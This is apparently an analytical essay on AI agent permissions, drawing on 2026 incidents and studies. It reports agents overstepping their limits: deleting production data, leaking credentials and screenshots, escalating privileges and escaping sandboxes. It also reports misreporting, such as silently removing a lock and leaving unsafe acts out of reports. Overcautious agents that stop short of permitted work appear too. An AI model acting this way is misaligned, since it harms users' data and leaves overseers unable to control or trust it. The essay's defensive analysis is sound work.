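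The usual rule for delegation, that an agent can pass on no more authority than it has, doesn't solve the problem. In the tracker example nobody passes on any authority, so the company follows the rule fully, but a stranger's text still reaches an agent that can deploy code. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking where information came from separately from who gave authority to whom. The session restrictions of Parkinson and colleagues cover helper agents that the assistant starts, but don't apply to data it hands to an unrelated agent.

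### How long and broad delegated work has become

METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this at 214 minutes for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. Its later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Crane says deleted his company's data, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

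METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 12-hour horizon means that the model fails about half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours, which is a poor record for an agent with access to a live service. The horizon does not measure how long an agent works unattended, which is what Fortune described in 2025 when it reported that Claude Opus 4 had coded by itself for nearly seven hours.

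Longer tasks aren't necessarily broader. An agent could spend a day translating a large program into another language with access to a single repository, while a five-minute repair to a live service might require access to four systems. METR's figures show that agents can take on longer tasks, but don't measure how many permissions those tasks require.

The number of available tools gives some evidence about the breadth of agents' tasks. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share were designed to take actions. Agents can therefore connect to many more tools than before. The count doesn't show how many of these tools people use, or how many a typical agent has at once.

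### Undo, backups and separated duties

Someone who relies on permissions can accept that broad tasks require dangerous permissions and try to make the damage temporary. Abdelwahab recommends making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its service so that anything deleted through its API can be recovered for 48 hours.

This approach has advantages over narrower permissions when deletion is part of the job, because the owner doesn't have to predict which deletions will be wrong. Grigorev's agent could have removed the duplicates immediately, and he could have restored anything it deleted by mistake. Grigorev, Lemkin and PocketOS all got their data back, so each loss was less serious than it first appeared.

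But the protection has to cover every way of performing the action. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours. The agent deleted the data through the programming interface, which had no delay.

Backups also have to be protected from the agent. Crane says that Railway kept his volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared with it. At first, the most recent copy he could restore was three months old. Tom's Hardware reports that Grigorev's agent deleted his recovery snapshots along with his database. A company can avoid this by letting an agent create backups but not delete them, which interferes very little with the agent's task.

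People also have to know that recovery is possible. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, and he seems to have believed it at first. The Stack found that, according to Replit's own instructions, a rollback would also reverse database changes.

Even a full recovery can come too late to prevent some of the harm. On the morning after the PocketOS deletion, customers arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. An undo window can't reverse a disclosure, and it helps with other mistakes only if someone notices them before it closes. A deleted archive that people consult once a month could easily become unrecoverable before anyone notices it's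 missing.

Separating duties can prevent some of these actions. Microsoft advises companies to use different roles or tools for gathering evidence and for making repairs, and to require extra approval for deleting data, exporting it or changing privileges. After its outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The separation has to apply to the agent as well as to the people around it. Gizmodo reports that Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people. In the December incident, the system reportedly treated the agent as an extension of an engineer with unusually broad permissions, so the agent could make the change without that approval.

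A company could also split the work between two agents, one with read-only access that diagnoses faults and another that deploys the repairs. The first agent then can't deploy anything itself, but if the second carries out whatever the first recommends, a mistaken diagnosis or a planted instruction will still reach the live service.

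## Do permissions stay narrow in use?

Permissions tend to widen because people need to get work done. When GitHub rejects the read-only assistant's fix for a failing build, for example, the user could make a new token that can write to that one repository. But they would have to pick the right permissions from a long list, and a wrong guess leads to another refusal. An old-style token that covers every repository works the first time, so the user chooses that instead. Once the build passes, nothing prompts them to withdraw the broad token, because excess permissions don't cause error messages.

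Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad increases in authority for this reason. Developers face a similar temptation earlier. Surapani and colleagues point out that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them a wide range of tools and credentials from the start.

An agent typically keeps write access for the whole session even if only one step needed it, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Lingering Authority and Revocable Capabilities* (2026), which compares how coding agents handle approvals. The security researcher Santos-Grueiro calls a permission that outlasts its use "lingering authority".

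An agent can also have too much access from the start without anyone deciding to grant it. Many agents work through their user's own account, so they inherit whatever access that person has accumulated. A programmer who has changed teams three times may still be able to write to the code of all three. This may have been harmless for years because the programmer had no reason to change the old teams' code. Parkinson and colleagues cite research which found that excess authority persists because the people who hold it mostly never use it, but an agent might use it if it is looking for a way to finish its task.

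Industry guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, which avoids inherited permissions. But someone must still choose its permissions, and a fixed set has the drawbacks already described.

### Excess permissions before AI agents

Parkinson and colleagues cite two measurements of how common excess permissions are. In one vendor's data on several cloud services, identities (accounts for people and programs) used only 1% of the permissions they held. In a separate study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs such as running a project's tests), 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

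These figures aren't about AI agents, and they don't measure danger directly. An account may need a permission it hardly ever uses, such as permission to restore a backup, so the other 99% isn't all excess. The GitHub figure counts over-privileged workflows but not the harm each could have done.

A workflow is an easy case for least privilege because its steps are written in a file, so its owner can work out in advance which permissions it needs. If people seldom trim a workflow's permissions, they will probably do no better with an agent whose needs change with every request.

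### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts are meant to let an agent start with little access and gain more only when a person agrees, but people approve nearly all of them. The most often repeated approval rate, 93%, comes from Anthropic's March 2026 account of Claude Code, which at the time asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic also warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. In August 2026 it gave a newer figure of 97%.

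A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. If 97 of every 100 requests are safe, a perfectly careful user will approve 97%, and Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands. To learn whether users notice the unsafe ones, someone has to show them commands known to be dangerous.

Anthropic ran such a test before it made auto mode the default. According to the website Hyrax, the testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the model that reviews commands in auto mode caught 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. However, Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was comparing people with its own product, and testers may take less care than they would with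 their own files.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts by reflex. That may be right, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A user might reject one because it is clumsy, without having checked it for dangers.

Some permission prompts are hard to answer even for users who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user's settings approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Users who turned prompts off accepted the risk to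 avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. All the reports describe harm, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes none.

Users who tire of permission prompts can also grant lasting access. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a study of 16 people in which only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. In the ordinary system used for comparison, that choice gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool, so a user tired of questions about one file could end up granting access to every file. The sample is too small to give a reliable percentage, but the problem exists whatever the exact figure.

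In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that requiring people to approve every action would become a rubber stamp, or that products requiring it would lose out to less safe ones. Both parts of the prediction seem to have come true. People approve almost every prompt, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, some developers switch the checks off because they want to start a large task and walk away.

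Approval fatigue is therefore a weak objection to the normal-technology view, which never relied on such prompts. It is a more serious problem for systems such as Progent and MiniScope, which fit permissions to the task but ask a person before expanding them. These systems could offer much weaker protection if the user has already answered fifty approval requests that day.

### A user study of permission choices

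*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) reports a study of a broader group than programmers who approve commands. The researchers asked 205 adults in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant of the future, and excluded two for invalid responses.

Each participant answered 5 questions about which tools and data the assistant would need for a request, then 20 about whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool. For each item of data, they could choose to share it always, share it once, refuse once or never share it. In 5 of the 20 permission questions, the researchers included data that the task didn't need. They asked about privacy attitudes at the start to make participants more careful, and included a warning with every permission question that the assistant might collect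 data it didn't need.

Still, 97% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once. Nobody made the appropriate choice every time, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of items. About 83% told the assistant at least once to share something automatically from then on.

They were more careful with data they recognized as sensitive. When a task needed a Social Security number, they withheld it about 46% of the time, which would have stopped the task. But they overshared the name of a Slack workspace, which sounds harmless and whose purpose is unclear, in 88.9% of cases. Software permissions tend to have similarly harmless-sounding, unclear names. Few users would know what harm could come from access to "workflows" or "packages".

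Participants agreed to share unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they mistook it for necessary data, and about 38% of the time even when they had correctly marked it as unnecessary. Better explanations would help with the mistakes, but wouldn't do much about people who share data they know is unnecessary.

Wu and colleagues propose having a model learn each user's preferences and answer permission requests on the user's behalf, so that users face fewer questions. Their version predicted people's choices with 85.1% accuracy, and 94.4% when it was confident. But they measured accuracy against what users chose, so a perfectly accurate model would grant permissions as freely as its user does.

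The study used imagined scenarios, and people might guard their real data more closely. But the setup may also have made them more careful than usual, because real software rarely asks about privacy first and then repeats a warning with each question. The study covers sharing personal data, not handing over credentials, so it is only indirect evidence about how a programmer would choose a token's scope.

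### What agents do with permissions they don't need

Excess permissions would matter less if agents didn't use them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether they do in 544 simulated scenarios. An agent gets a task, five turns and six tools, three ordinary ones and three that carry more privilege than the task requires. Any of the six can finish the task alone. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

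Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent picks a tool while a less privileged tool that would be sufficient remains untried. Six of the eleven models made such a choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors had a large effect on tool choice. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 more after trying a single ordinary tool, and in another 35 after trying two. Most models were especially likely to pick tools that used administrator access or skipped a safety check. They were less likely to pick tools that affected more people or systems than necessary.

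The benchmark also undercounts switches to powerful tools. It stops counting them once an agent has tried each ordinary tool once, even though every ordinary tool works on the second attempt. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models in October 2026 and counted these later switches too. By the original measure, Kimi K2.5 chose a powerful tool too early in 18.0% of scenarios, but it used one at some point in 87.3%.

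The researchers mainly asked whether it helps to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel department's usual process, with its checks and notifications. The more powerful tools write straight into the database, force the change through without the department, or use master credentials to change every company directory at once. The researchers labeled each tool with its class (read, write or administer) and a cost rating from 1 to 10. In this scenario, the ordinary tools were rated 3 or 4 and the powerful ones 8 or 9.

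In other runs they instead told the agent to use the least privilege it could and, after an error, to retry at the same level first. In a further set they used both the labels and this instruction. The agent could ignore either one. The table gives, for each of five models, the percentage of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
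|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 | 73.0 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 67.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the switch. With Qwen3.5-397B, they reduced early use of powerful tools by 19.3 percentage points, but later use rose by 15.1 points. In one scenario, this model had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and immediately switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

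Labels giving each tool's typical response time didn't have the same effect, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege and not just to extra text. On two small models, the privilege labels still worked when 30% of their values were random. Labels that don't have to be fully accurate are easy to produce, but an agent may also follow a wrong label, including one an attacker has changed.

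Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but with neither the labels nor the instruction it finished only 19.9% of the scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. Failing this way is safe, but it returns the problem to the user, who may be in a hurry and respond by granting broad permissions.

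These experiments show that an agent can use authority it doesn't need without an attacker, a hidden goal or even a difficult task. An administrator who leaves a powerful tool in place, assuming the agent won't need it, is relying on the agent to leave it alone, and models differ a lot in whether they do. The percentages don't show how often agents use excess permissions in real work, because the tools and errors were simulated and neither experiment included the newest models. The errors were also temporary faults, so we can learn little from them about what an agent does when a system refuses it permission.

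Agents also sometimes go beyond a task when nothing has failed. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests and looked for actions the user hadn't authorized, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code took no such actions when the request stated what it was allowed to do, but it took them in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed that statement. Stating the limits evidently helps, but most people don't write them into every request.

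*SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate, 19.51%, for harmless tasks across several agents and models. In one task, the user asked only to move an old database to a new format, and all four agents shown exposed live credentials while doing it. The researchers designed their scenarios to bring out this behavior, so it is probably rarer in ordinary use.

### Letting agents choose their own permissions

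If people grant too many permissions, an agent might be able to work out a better set itself. Yan, Weng and colleagues tested this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026). They gave models 120 realistic command-line tasks and asked them to list which files the agent should be able to read, write or run. People had reviewed the correct answers, and the researchers ran programs to check whether each list let the agent finish the task and whether it let an attack succeed.

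The models often left out files the task needed and included sensitive ones it didn't, all in the same list. Making models more cautious isn't enough, since a more cautious model might leave out even more of what it needs. Letting the models reason for longer didn't fix this either, because each model became more consistent in granting either too much or too little.

Splitting the job into two stages worked better. The model first imagines carrying out the task step by step and lists everything it might access, then questions each entry. On models that tended to grant too few permissions, this raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8%. It also made attacks less successful on every model tested.

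Training can also teach an agent to grant narrower permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent that checks a reported boundary change by giving parts of the work to helper agents. Before training, the main agent gave the helper that analyzed satellite images a whole folder and three tools for reading and searching it. After training, it gave that helper three files and one tool. The trained version finished the job in all five attempts and the untrained version in four. Five attempts at one job are weak evidence, but they show that narrower access doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

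An agent that has to answer permission requests itself in the middle of a task may be less careful. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone by tapping the screen, showing them an out-of-place permission pop-up from a calendar app. Across the four models, the agents tapped "Allow" in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. In the calendar task, they seem to have treated the request as part of the job because it came from the app the task called for.

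### The Kiro outage

The disputed Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) involved several of these problems. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one of the newspaper's sources as saying that the engineers let the agent deal with the issue "without intervention".

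Amazon blames the interruption on a misconfigured role. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorization before every action unless its user configures it differently. Amazon also said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption, and that the newspaper's claim of a second such event was "entirely false".

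Amazon defends its agent with this explanation, but it is also good evidence that permissions don't stay narrow. AWS designs and sells the access controls that many other companies use. If one of its own engineers could have an unexpectedly broad role that nobody corrected until an agent had used it on a live service, less expert companies probably have many such roles.

Amazon's published account also leaves open what happened to the approval prompt. The engineer may have approved the deletion, in which case the prompt failed to make a person stop and think, or someone may have configured Kiro to skip the prompt. The answer matters for the remedy, because an extra prompt would do little if the engineer had already approved the deletion at the first one.

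Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the role rather than the agent. The Financial Times' sources are anonymous and may have their own complaints. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. Pressure to use an agent gives engineers another reason to let it continue when its permissions are wrong, though this doesn't explain the outage.

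### Keeping permissions narrow

A common reply is that companies should ask people for approval less often. A sandbox can help, since an agent that can't affect anything outside it needs little approval for what it does inside. But users can widen a sandbox's permissions, just as they can a token's. A user whose agent can't reach the network in the middle of a job will be tempted to allow access to all of it.

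Asking fewer questions also isn't enough. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who become more likely to approve with each prompt they see, and found that removing prompts helps only if the remaining ones are about the actions that matter. The paper assumed how quickly users tire, so the result shows a pattern but not its size. The paper also suggests that prompts can be rare. With simulated approvers, its system completed all 97 harmless tasks while asking about 0.75 questions per task.

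Designers can also limit the harm from a careless approval. *Options, Not Clicks* describes ConLeash, a system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a specific boundary, such as a particular resource, rather than to everything the tool can do. A user who clicks it without reading therefore grants much less. This seems more promising than asking users to read more carefully.

Anthropic responded by having a model do most of the reviewing. The model caught many more dangerous commands than the testers did, and it didn't get worse over a session. But it isn't reliable enough to replace narrow permissions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewer missed about 9 of 52 overeager actions (17%). Those actions are closer to workarounds than most dangerous commands are. Automatic review also encourages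 people to leave agents alone for longer, so an action it misses may go unnoticed for hours.

Expiring credentials address permissions that nobody withdraws. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that agents hold no long-lived secrets and instead get a short-lived credential for each operation from a separate service. A forgotten token stops working by itself. Elastic least privilege applies the same idea to all of an agent's extra permissions.

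A credential that expires grants just as much access while it lasts, and expiry makes more tasks fail partway through. In the tool experiments, temporary errors pushed most models toward more powerful tools. A company that shortens the life of its credentials therefore needs to make renewal easy, or its agents and their users will look for credentials that last longer. If renewal is automatic, the service has to check that the task still needs the access, because otherwise the credential is permanent in practice.

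Companies might do all this without being told to, since many of their agents' mistakes hurt them directly. After the Kiro outage, Amazon required peer review for access to live systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expected market pressure to work in roughly this way, although the requirement came after the damage. Market pressure also discourages precautions. Anthropic says that among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users produce about 25% more pull requests. That figure comes from the vendor, and the people who adopted the feature may have been more productive anyway. But a manager can see such a gain every week, while an excess permission does no harm until something goes wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions.

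If companies were liable for their agents' actions, as Kapoor and Narayanan want, a court would have to decide who was responsible for the permissions. The company that sells an agent could argue, as Amazon did, that the customer gave it too broad a role. The customer could answer that the broad role was the easiest to choose, much as PocketOS's founder complained about Railway's tokens. If vendors had to bear part of the cost when their default settings were too broad, they would have a reason to make narrow roles the easiest to choose.

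## Can agents find ways around a permission boundary?

In November 2026 NordLayer, a company that sells network security, described two cases from ordinary office work. In one, according to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review some proposed changes, and the project's instructions directed it to get an access token from a settings file. The file also contained production passwords and credentials for two other company systems. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time sent the contents to an outside AI service. In a copy of the project without the file, it collected all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then admitted it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

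In the other case, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from the company's documentation site, but the assistant's official connection seemed to block them. The employee asked whether a new token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The workaround was the employee's idea. The company had restricted one connection, but employees could still create another.

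NordLayer found both cases with a product it sells, and two cases are too few to show how common the problem is. Glow, another security company, reported a workaround on a much larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* explains that reviewers like to see screenshots next to a proposed code change, but the command-line tool that agents use couldn't attach images in private repositories, so agents put the images in public repositories and linked to them. Glow found more than 13,000 private images from over 300 organizations, some showing financial data or unreleased products. In one case, agents had saved the trick as a reusable instruction, and many of them used it for every piece of work.

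The agents that published the screenshots used only permissions they had. In 93% of cases, the public repository was under the developer's own username, not the company's account, so an administrator who had restricted the company's repositories could still have missed it.

### How often agents work around a refusal

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model simulate the user and the tool outputs from there. They steered the sessions into three situations and tested three recent models, for 900 runs.

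In one situation, the agent had to edit a file and got a read-only error. The models tried to get past the protection in 87–94% of runs. In another, the agent's own credential had stopped working, and a nearby file contained a valid one belonging to a named colleague. The models used it in only 1–6% of runs. That figure is probably too low, because in some runs the agent never came across the credential, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. A read-only setting can look like a mistake that needs fixing, while a colleague's name makes it fairly obvious that the credential is someone else's.

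Lim and Neo repeated those runs with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions, to find out whether the models had misunderstood the read-only error. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then made no attempts to get past the protection, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 runs. In one of them, it called the rule a hard constraint and concluded, "I need to work around it."

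The 87–94% figure counts attempts, and the replies to those attempts were simulated. It is also a poor measure of how well real permissions hold. If an agent's account owns a file, the agent can usually make the file writable again, so the read-only setting is a weak limit. The figure is still useful evidence of how agents are disposed to act. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified a lock as deliberate protection, removed it, described this as a routine repair, and never mentioned it to the user again.

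Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents working computers and introduced ordinary errors, such as missing files and web pages that wouldn't load. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agent did something the researchers considered unsafe, a broad category that included unsupported claims and unrequested emails. Agents left half of these actions out of their reports to the user. In one test, the agent had to summarize a file it wasn't allowed to read, on a machine where it could give itself administrator rights without a password. Agents using GPT-5 raised their own privileges in 22 of 72 runs. The rate varied with the software around the model, from 1 in 18 runs with each of two agent programs to 14 in 18 with a third. A company that has tested a model in one program therefore can't assume it will behave the same way in another.

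Other tests found much lower rates. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as submitting a job from someone else's more powerful account. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

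An administrator applying least privilege may make the permissions slightly too narrow for a task. That blocks the official route, which is when these agents were most likely to take a forbidden one. The administrator can reduce this problem by giving the agent an easy way to request more permissions.

Some agents are more cautious than their users would like. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), researchers asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice telling agents to stay out. The agents had working access, so nothing but the notice discouraged them from continuing. Claude Code agents gave the notice more weight than a statement in their instructions that the owner had approved the check, and declined to continue.

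Developers have also reported workarounds they found in their own monitoring. Lim and Neo quote Anthropic's description of "rare instances" in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to circumvent restrictions to reach a user's goal. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users authorized to keep a task running, in one case by copying access tokens to another machine. These reports are valuable because they come from real use, but outsiders can't examine the records behind them.

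### What makes a permission binding

For a permission to limit what an agent can do, four things have to be true:

1. The policy covers every route to the protected resource.
2. The software that enforces the policy has no flaw that the agent can use.
3. No stronger credential is within the agent's reach.
4. The systems outside the boundary have adequate protection of their own.

When GitHub rejects the read-only assistant's attempt to fix a build, for example, the rejection blocks the change only if GitHub's check works properly, the assistant has no other way to write to the repository, and the machine holds no token with write access. If the assistant tries another company's server instead, the result depends on how well that company has protected that server.

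A policy has to cover every route an agent could take, and the screenshot leak shows how easily it can miss one. The private repositories stayed private, but the images leaked through public repositories that nobody had thought to forbid. A policy also has to limit what an agent may do with a resource once it has access. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives the example of a gym-booking agent. Its permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on.

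*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, which crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs with neutral instructions and no enforced check. The paper attributes the absence of crossings in other runs to the check. But people can rarely prove that large software systems have no flaws, so when they call a boundary sound, they usually mean that nobody has found a flaw yet.

*Keeping stronger credentials away.* *Optional Traps* (2026) studied agents that were trying to steal data from a system with an exposed credential. After the researchers removed the credential, none of 20 sessions succeeded. Adding decoy credentials didn't prevent any more thefts, but it helped detect the intruders. In another test, a legitimate agent running a small model used a decoy that looked like a leaked credential instead of its assigned one, and the system revoked its access. That agent already had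 the permissions it needed, so giving agents sufficient permissions won't necessarily stop them from using stray credentials.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* suggests that companies often fail to meet these conditions. Over six months, NVIDIA's security testers kept finding the same four faults in the agents they exploited. The agents answered people who shouldn't have had access to them, could run any code, had unrestricted network connections, or could read credentials stored as plain text. The testers could often collect an agent's credentials and use them elsewhere. Because these findings cover only agents that the testers exploited, they don't show how common the faults are among all agents.

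Of these conditions, the company that deploys an agent has the least control over the security of outside systems. It can search its own machines for stray access tokens, but it can't fix a server that belongs to someone else. If the agent needs an open internet connection, the harm it can do depends partly on the security of every site it can reach. Restricting the agent to a short list of permitted sites greatly reduces this problem.

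### Why persistence and numbers matter

The earlier calculation about different routes past a boundary also applies to repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 63%. If better engineering cut the chance per attempt to 0.01%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would fall to about 10%, but it would return to about 63% if the agents made 10,000 attempts.

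Large numbers of runs also make rare behavior hard to find in testing. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents of unauthorized access to real systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. Someone who read a few hundred of these transcripts would very probably have found none of the incidents.

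The calculation has two serious limits. If a boundary has no usable flaw, the chance per attempt is zero, and even a million attempts will fail. Attempts on the same boundary also aren't independent, because they all depend on whether that boundary has a usable flaw.

Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the boundary has a usable flaw, and that each attempt has a 2% chance of finding it if it exists. A single attempt still has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (5% of 2%), but the results for many attempts are very different.

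| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if attempts are independent | Chance if all depend on one possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 5.0% |

If *q* is the probability that a usable flaw exists and *r* is the chance that one attempt finds it, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is *q* × (1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ). As *n* grows, this approaches *q*, because persistent agents are very likely to find a flaw if there is one but can't get past a boundary that has none. *q* depends mostly on the engineers who build the boundary, and the agents' persistence determines how quickly the risk approaches *q*.

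This partly supports both sides of the argument about dispositions. Engineers can protect a company from thousands of persistent agents by making *q* small. But *q* also depends on the agents' abilities, so the same boundary could have a *q* of 1% for this year's agents and 10% for next year's.

In real attempts, an agent can also learn from a refusal. *KAIJU* (2026) warns that an error message explaining why a call was blocked helps the agent find the policy's limits, so it can rephrase the command or try another tool. The paper's design returns only a general failure message. But in *LEANGUARD* (2026), a small model made about 1.9 attempts for each forbidden action without explanations and about 1.4 with them. Across all the models tested, agents given explanations also more often found a legitimate way to do the task, such as getting the confirmation they lacked.

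If the check has no gaps, explanations are probably the better choice for ordinary tasks, because knowing the rules won't help an agent get past it. Repeating an identical call won't help either, so a count of blocked calls can overstate the threat an agent poses. Varied attempts are more worrying. When one route failed in Lim and Neo's read-only tests, models often tried others, and one run of Kimi K3 tried six.

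### The incidents and tests of 2026

The best-known cases of agents crossing boundaries in 2026 came from security testing and model development.

- In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*.
- OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models soon after disclosing this.
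- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.
- In AISI's simulated tests, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had loosened some safeguards before two of these. For the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, it relaxed the protections that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for dangerous hacking activity, switched off. The rates therefore don't measure how often the public version of either model would attack another company's systems during ordinary work. An agent asked to exploit software flaws is also already using the skills it needs to escape, unlike an agent summarizing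 issues.

But safeguards against hacking may do little to stop simpler workarounds. Using a token from a settings file or publishing a screenshot requires no hacking, and a filter that looks for attacks could easily treat either as normal work. The incidents probably overstate the risk that an office assistant will break into another company. The NordLayer and Glow cases are better evidence of what it might do with the access available to it.

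AISI's comparison of the two models is also hard to interpret, because the rate that is more than four times as high for GPT-6 Astra counts completed attacks. Astra, the newer model, might start attacks more often, or it might start them equally often and finish more of them. Better alignment would be the natural remedy if it starts more attacks, and a stronger boundary would help in either case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) raises the related question of whether several leading companies' models have now crossed the same capability threshold.

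### Whether capability is outgrowing the precautions

Many practitioners argued that known precautions would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and Kapoor and Narayanan agreed. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach.

Saxe also said that companies had run tests like this one for years, and that the difference this time was the models' greater capability. The attack is therefore evidence for both views. OpenAI could have prevented it with old methods, but weaker agents probably wouldn't have carried it out even without those methods in place.

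Some evidence from stronger boundaries also suggests that agents' capabilities are outgrowing existing precautions. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) points to a test of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that engineers often use to isolate software. Based on how often GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped and how it did so, the tester concluded that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, said in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* that researchers need to strengthen sandboxes. His group published designs for new software and hardware for this purpose in 2025, when some people still dismissed such escapes as science fiction.

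These are reasons to doubt that standard isolation will be enough, but they don't show that stronger isolation will fail. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a specialized model, and the virtual machine was an off-the-shelf product with features an isolated test doesn't need, such as a display. Removing those features leaves fewer places for a flaw. The hardest agents to contain will be those that need many connections for their work, because each connection adds software that could have a flaw.

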